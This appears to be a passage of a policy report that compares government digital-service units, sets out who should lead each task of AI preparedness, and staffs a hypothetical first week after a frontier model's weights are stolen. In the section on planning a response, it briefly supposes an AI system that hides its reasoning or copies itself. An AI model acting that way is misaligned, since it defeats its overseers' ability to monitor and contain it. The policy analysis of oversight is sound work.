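Officials have not said which algorithms are affected, or whether exploiting the weaknesses would require a quantum computer. Outsiders have drawn conclusions from the list of methods the NSA told operators to remove, but the NSA did not say that those methods were broken. According to Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. That is hard to reconcile with the NSA's advice to use larger RSA keys as a stopgap. Prince may have been speaking out of caution, but a bank's security team cannot tell whether he was.

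It is also unclear how long the government has known. Reuters reported on 6 December that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. According to Faisal's account of that report, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (2026), Anthropic paused in October. If that is right, the agency was probably worried several weeks before it warned the public. Soghoian asks whether the NSA had found the same weaknesses years ago and kept them to itself, but no public evidence shows that it had.

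The rules for future research are unsettled. The Reuters report, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, says the NSA was considering security clearances for people doing sensitive work and limits on what commercial AI users could do. The agency might also get a first look at significant findings, according to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI down (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

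Clearances would make leaks less likely, but they could shut out many of the best cryptographers, who are not American or would refuse to work in secret. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Keeping academics away from new findings would also prevent the kind of open checking that the lattice results received.

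The outcome depends mostly on work that has barely begun. The switch may go smoothly, or haste may cause new failures. Someone else may find the weaknesses before the switch is finished, and a spy agency that starts reading the messages it has recorded will have good reason to keep that secret.

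## How engineering and domain knowledge were combined across the cases

Cryptographers made the main judgements about the findings of late 2026, and engineers did the slower work of replacing the algorithms. At HealthCare.gov, outside engineers sat beside officials who knew the insurance rules. Both arrangements worked reasonably well, so there is probably no single right way to divide the work. The table compares the main cases on specification, authority, domain expertise and what lasted.

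| Case and result | Was the problem well specified? | Who held authority? | Did domain experts shape decisions? | What lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov repair: worked | Yes, the faults were visible | A federal manager; the engineers had none | Yes, policy staff worked alongside engineers | A permanent reliability team |
| Medicaid renewals: worked | Yes, federal rules set the goal | The states | Yes, caseworkers and policy staff | Corrected state software |
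| Direct File: users liked it, the administration closed it | Yes | The tax agency | Yes, tax experts were on the team | Little |
| Login.gov: widely used, but mis-sold | Yes, in a federal standard | GSA's technologists | No, managers sold it without a required check | The service |
| GOV.UK: worked | Yes | GDS, with ministers' backing | Partly, departments supplied the facts | The site |
| Farm payments, 2015: website failed | No, departments disagreed on priorities | Split between three bodies | Too little | A payment system that improved after GDS withdrew |
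| Verify: far below forecast | Partly, it suited few departments' users | GDS, but departments could refuse | Little | Nothing directly; One Login replaced it |
| First NHS app: abandoned | Yes | NHSX and the health secretary | Yes, epidemiologists chose the design | A tested alternative |
| Second NHS app: worked | Yes | A managing director within NHS Test and Trace | Yes, reviewers could stop a feature | Published evidence of its effect |
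| Operation Warp Speed: worked until doses reached the states | Yes | A vaccine scientist and a general | Yes, and the drug regulator judged safety | Authorised vaccines |
| DOGE's contract cuts: mostly unproven savings | No, it counted ceilings as savings | Agency heads on paper, DOGE often in practice | Rarely | Cancellations, some of them reversed |
| UK AI Security Institute: strong tests, uncertain influence | Partly, the threat keeps changing | The institute runs tests but cannot compel companies | Yes, security agencies helped design them | An institute without a statute |
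| June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models: lifted after 18 days | Unclear | The commerce secretary | Little public sign of it | A precedent |
| Cryptography findings: calm early response | Yes, to cryptographers | Security and standards agencies | Yes, they led | Too early to say |

Domain experts shaped decisions in most of the successes and in only one of the clear failures, the first NHS app. That project had experts on disease but lacked expertise in phones, and it is not always obvious beforehand which subject will decide the outcome. GOV.UK is a milder exception to the pattern, since GDS's own staff did most of the design. Publishing information probably takes less specialist knowledge than paying subsidies.

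Hindsight may bias these judgments, because anyone deciding whether experts "shaped decisions" already knows how the project ended. Auditors also search harder for ignored warnings after a failure. They counted 18 at HealthCare.gov, but nobody has counted the warnings that successful teams ignored without harm.

### Research on digital government units

Academic researchers have studied more units than these, though mostly by asking the people inside them. *Digital government units* (Clarke, 2019) compared six early units in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, using public documents from 2011 to 2017 and five interviews, all with GDS officials. Clarke found some evidence that methods such as releasing early versions and testing them with users worked, but much less evidence that a government needed a special unit to use them, since Estonia and New Zealand had done well without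 one.

In *Digital service teams in government*, Mergel interviewed 75 people from eight teams in seven countries. She counted Estonia's central technology office as one of the teams, so whether Estonia is evidence for or against special units depends on how they are defined. All but one of the teams had leaders from private companies, and politicians gave the teams "air cover" when they took unpopular decisions. Mergel found further teams by asking each team's founders whom they had copied, a method more likely to find admired teams than forgotten ones. She states that her data do not reflect how well the teams performed, so her proposal that more central authority makes a team more effective is a hypothesis.

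Kattel and Takala's *Dynamic capabilities in the public sector* (2021) argues, based on interviews with current and former GDS staff, that GDS succeeded by bringing new skills into government, then weakened itself by spreading those skills so widely that it no longer stood out. If this is right, it would be a good outcome for a body of AI specialists to decline because its skills had spread across government.

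Other explanations for GDS's decline are less flattering. Clarke reports that departments challenged its power over their spending and rejected its shared systems, and that some observers blamed these fights for the departure of its senior leaders from 2015. The Oxford Internet Institute described three of the largest departments as critics that might take over its territory. Former staff would probably prefer to believe that GDS declined because it had succeeded, and Kattel (2022), in *Dynamic capabilities of the public sector*, acknowledges that the interviews give a "predominantly internal viewpoint".

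Interviews like these can explain why ministers set up the units and how the staff saw their job, but not whether a department would have done as well without one. The only evidence on that question for any team in the table is the Medicaid study, which compared states that had the team's help with states that did not.

### Testing the other explanations

GDS was moving departments onto GOV.UK in the same years that it was reshaping the farm payments programme, so the quality of its engineers can hardly explain why the results differed. The comparison is imperfect because GDS's help to the farm programme was patchy. A lack of skills certainly did harm. Defra, for example, could not hire the few people able to connect its systems. But skilled people can also come from inside government. Mergel describes how Denmark gave 25 mostly young people, mainly from its ministries, three years to develop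 ideas and build some of the technology. The government later created an agency to continue the work and put one of the 25 in charge.

**Political authority.** DOGE had more power than any other unit in the table but some of the worst results, even by its own measure. The Medicaid team had no power over the states but has the best evidence of success. GDS had the same spending controls during its best and worst projects.

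Authority can still achieve things that persuasion cannot. Kattel credits GDS's spending controls and online marketplace with opening up government IT purchasing. In 2009, fewer than 20 companies received 80% of annual IT spending. By October 2018, almost 5,100 suppliers were on the marketplace, though that number does not show how much spending moved away from the largest companies.

Clarke suspects that strong central control is right in theory but often less effective in practice, because departments resent it. One departmental manager said in 2013 that GDS staff were "not troubled by the twin demons of modesty and humility". The effect of authority is hard to separate from the effect of willingness, since a unit without power works only with bodies that want its help. GDS's own work at the driver licensing agency went well, which Global Government Forum's *The rise and fall of GDS* attributes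 partly to a willing partner.

The type of problem is the most serious rival explanation. At HealthCare.gov, the same organisation with the same backing quickly fixed the faults users could see, but was still struggling with payments to insurers two years later. The successes mostly involved a clear goal and quick evidence of whether a change had worked.

Results differed even when the problem was the same, so the type of problem cannot explain those differences. Every state had to renew Medicaid coverage under the same federal rules, yet states with similar written policies got very different results. Results also differed between the two contact-tracing apps that Britain built within a few months. DOGE left a military health contract alone after officials explained it, but elsewhere went ahead with cuts that managers could have warned against.

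The time available did not alone determine whether the work succeeded. The farm programme failed despite having more than two years, while the cryptographers assessed Anthropic's lattice results in two weeks. Speed did the most harm when people used it as a reason not to ask anybody. Veterans Affairs staff could have explained a contract's purpose in a ten-minute conversation, but they had only 255 characters in which to do it.

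Clarke notes that digital units tended to start with "low hanging fruit" to justify their funding. A later audit found that GDS and departments had struggled with more complicated programmes. GDS reported that only 12 of its 25 exemplar projects would bring benefits greater than their development costs within ten years, and that ten would not. Liam Maxwell had told MPs that 20 of the 25 succeeded, presumably by a different measure.

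The American teams also chose favourable conditions, except at HealthCare.gov. 18F worked for agencies that had asked for it, and the Medicaid team picked states able to use its help. A similar team would probably achieve less than these teams did overall on problems it could not refuse, and AI preparedness consists largely of such problems.

Fourteen cases are too few to separate five overlapping explanations with any confidence. The type of problem seems to best explain how hard a project was. Among projects of similar difficulty, whether people who knew the work could change the plan mattered more than how skilled, powerful or hurried the engineers were.

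### What the practitioners concluded in 2026

Former members of the American units have held their own inquiry. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation in Washington, ran it with Georgetown University's Beeck Center, and more than 100 practitioners from federal, state and local government took part. They signed up for workshops in February and March 2026 or answered an anonymous survey, according to FAS's *Introducing Digital Service Retros*. The project also built on interviews with nearly 50 former federal digital staff, according to Vinton and Overmann.

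The organisers had hoped to find obvious patterns, but Vinton writes in *What Did Civic Tech Learn in the Last Decade* that the main pattern was that "there are no patterns". People joined digital teams expecting very different jobs. The teams did not know how to get things done in an agency, and agencies did not know how to work with them. Nobody had agreed on what counted as success, so the teams were "grading their own homework", in the words of the Federation of American Scientists' *What We Recommend for Building Better Digital Service Teams, Initiatives, and Results*.

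Their second complaint was that good work did not spread. A team would improve one service and win over a few allies, then start again elsewhere with the same struggles over hiring and security approval. FAS recommends making technologists as easy to hire as lawyers and assigning a dedicated team to turn successful exceptions into normal practice.

The advice most relevant to AI preparedness is to fit the team to the problem. Participants said the US Digital Service and 18F often failed to do this, mainly because they were understaffed. Governments tended to hire the same mix of skills whatever the task, and to treat having a digital team as an achievement in itself. *Building Better Digital Service Teams, Initiatives, and Results* (Vinton, Savaiano and Sigelmann, 2026) recommends different kinds of team for crisis response, modernisation, implementation, building products, and running them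 afterwards.

For a lasting public service, FAS prefers a "service team" that adds programme staff, policy staff and often lawyers to the usual engineers and designers. Its example is Direct File, where it says the most important choice was to give one accountable person the power to make daily decisions. Vinton helped design Direct File and is not a neutral judge of it. FAS also argues that such teams are harder to disband because the service they run is permanent. Direct File is a poor example, since the administration closed it even though Americans still have to file taxes.

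People who volunteer for workshops about digital teams are likely to believe in such teams, and many of the participants had just seen their own abolished. An agency lawyer or contractor who had found 18F exasperating would probably have made different recommendations. AI was also not a major topic of the workshops. The practitioners' accounts of their own failures are still valuable, because they had little reason to invent them.

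### Five ways to combine the skills

The founders of the US Digital Service already believed that engineers needed to work alongside people with institutional knowledge, according to the U.S. Digital Service Founding Archive's *United States Digital Service Origins*, an oral history with nearly 50 interviews. Deciding how to arrange this was harder, and the cases show five main approaches.

Engineers can simply advise the official responsible for the result, which takes few resources and leaves that official in control. This works if the official understands the advice and has to respond to it. Typically, the official receives a warning and does not act on it. GDS's own Verify team told Defra to offer farmers another way to register, but Defra opened registration without one.

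An embedded team works inside an agency, which must want help and be able to spare experienced staff to work with the team. Mergel's interviewees at 18F insisted that a client's representative take part from the first day. The usual weakness is that after the team leaves, nobody remaining can maintain what it built or solve the next problem. Some states may find this with their new Medicaid rules.

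A scientist and a general led Operation Warp Speed together. Pairing leaders suits a project that divides cleanly, as vaccines divided into research and supply, provided someone above both can settle disputes. It fails when one leader speaks for the other's half of the work, as General Perna did when he promised doses that had not cleared quality checks. It also fits poorly with the practitioners' advice to have a single owner, which they gave because many projects in the retrospectives had stalled when too many people had a say. The farm programme had a worse version of this problem, as four successive leaders each changed its priorities.

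Specialists can lead, with engineers on their staff. The cryptography response came closest to this arrangement, which suits problems where the decisive judgement is not about software. Having a senior engineer in meetings helps only if that person can interrupt, and the leaders must still know enough to recognise technical trouble. CMS's leaders did not see that being shown still images instead of a live demonstration was a warning.

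Engineers can also hold a veto, as GDS did through its spending controls. A veto works best on a narrow question that engineers understand, such as whether a system is secure enough to launch. It becomes dangerous when they use it to redesign another department's programme, because that department must answer for their choices. Clarke thinks ministers may be right to resist this, since Parliament will blame them for the result. GDS later had departments review one another's projects, and *Digital units* (Ross, 2020) reported that central digital units around the world were moving from coercion towards support. FAS nevertheless wants an American digital department that approves services before launch, as GDS does.

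Domain experts can also hold a veto, as the drug regulator did over the vaccines and reviewers did over the second NHS app. These vetoes were probably useful because neither the regulator nor the reviewers were responsible for delivering the product on time.

### Who should lead each task

The six tasks of AI preparedness need different arrangements. The table shows who should lead each one and who must be able to object.

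| Task | Who should lead | Who must be able to object | What they might catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | AI evaluators, paired with a specialist in the danger | Security staff outside the test team | A test that could reach real targets |
| Assessing the threat | Intelligence analysts | AI researchers and scientists in the relevant field | An ability that analysts have misjudged |
| Securing systems | Security engineers | The people who operate the system | A repair that shuts down essential equipment |
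| Planning a response | Emergency managers | Engineers and every agency named in the plan | An order that nobody can carry out |
| Writing and enforcing rules | Lawyers and regulators | AI evaluators and people who run online services | A narrow ban that cuts off everybody |
| Keeping services running | Programme agencies | Engineers and front-line staff | A backup that no longer works |

Engineers have the best claim to lead on testing and security, but the UK institute still depended on outside specialists to make its cyber tests realistic. Its August accident is also a good reason to let someone outside the team halt a test.

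The row on planning a response is the most disputable. Most of the plan will deal with legal authority and public safety, matters emergency managers have handled many times. But they have never dealt with a system that hides its reasoning or copies itself, so engineers must be able to reject a plan's assumptions.

An objection should go straight to the person making the decision, who must answer it in writing, within hours if necessary. That would have exposed many of the errors in the table of cases. Giving everyone a veto would produce the stalled projects that practitioners complained about. A veto makes sense in only a few places, such as stopping an unsafe test, where a day's delay does little harm compared with an accident.

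### Staffing the first week after a theft

In one of LawAI's scenarios, an anarchist hacker group steals the weights of a frontier model that is good at biological design. The developer had been holding the model back while it built safeguards. The thieves post the weights online, and intelligence agencies notice several groups trying to download them.

LawAI lists only two of its eight categories of AI specialist for this scenario, model evaluation and adversarial defence. The table suggests what the whole team might look like in the United States. **All the numbers are illustrative.**

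| Role | People | Employer | Main job in the first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident lead, with an AI deputy and a biosecurity deputy | 3 | Homeland Security, the Commerce Department and the health department | Make decisions and answer objections |
| AI evaluators | 8 | Five from the Commerce Department's AI centre, three from nonprofit testing organisations | Find out what the model can do without safeguards |
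| Developer's engineers | 6 | The company that lost the model | Explain the model and confirm what the thieves took |
| Biosecurity specialists | 8 | The health department and national laboratories | Choose the tests and judge the results |
| Security investigators | 10 | The FBI, the federal cybersecurity agency and private security companies | Trace the break-in and help other developers close the same gap |
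| Intelligence analysts | 6 | Intelligence agencies | Work out who is downloading the files and why |
| Engineers who track computing use | 4 | Cloud companies and national laboratories | Look for people running the model on rented computers |
| Lawyers | 4 | The Justice and Commerce departments | Establish who may order what |
| Public health and emergency managers | 6 | The health department and state agencies | Prepare laboratories and hospitals |
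| Press officers | 2 | Homeland Security | Prepare public statements |

About a third of these 57 people would be AI specialists, and about half would be technologists, counting the security investigators. A career emergency manager from Homeland Security would lead, because most of the decisions concern disease, law and public warnings. The two deputies would make sure the lead heard directly from both sides. If the model's main danger were hacking, network defenders would replace most of the biologists, and the rest of the team would change little.

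On the first day, the lead has to find out whether the thieves are still in the developer's network. Disconnecting the network would protect the developer's other models but might destroy evidence, so the security investigators should be able to object. Other developers need a warning that day, even if the investigators know little, because the same thieves may already be in their networks.

The decision on the second day is whether to ask companies that make custom DNA to check their customers more strictly. It does not need to wait for test results, because the request takes little effort and is easy to withdraw, and the biosecurity specialists can judge whether stricter checks would catch the most likely orders.

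Testing would take longer. The evaluators could start with the developer's own results, since the company presumably had a reason for holding the model back, but they should repeat the important tests themselves. The company's engineers may correct misunderstandings but should not decide how serious the theft is. The biosecurity specialists would compare the model with those anyone can already download. If those are nearly as capable, the theft changes much less than the headlines will suggest.

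By the third or fourth day, the intelligence analysts and the public health officials may disagree. The analysts might want to leave one download site running to see who uses it. The public health officials would want every copy taken down, though some hosting services ignore legal requests. The lead should decide after hearing both and record the reasons. The lead also has to choose how much to tell the public, since an announcement would draw attention to the files but saying nothing would leave laboratories unprepared. Briefing state laboratories privately first would gain a day or two at most.

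Federal hiring takes months even by the faster routes, so nearly everyone on the list must already work for the government, have a contract with it or have passed its vetting. The developer's engineers could start at once if they stayed away from classified intelligence. The five evaluators would be a noticeable share of the staff at a centre that can pay for only a few dozen people, and its other tests would probably stop.

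At the end of the week, the lead must choose a permanent agency to take over, because nobody can recall the copies of the stolen model and people may improve it with further training. Someone will have to test it again after the borrowed experts have left.
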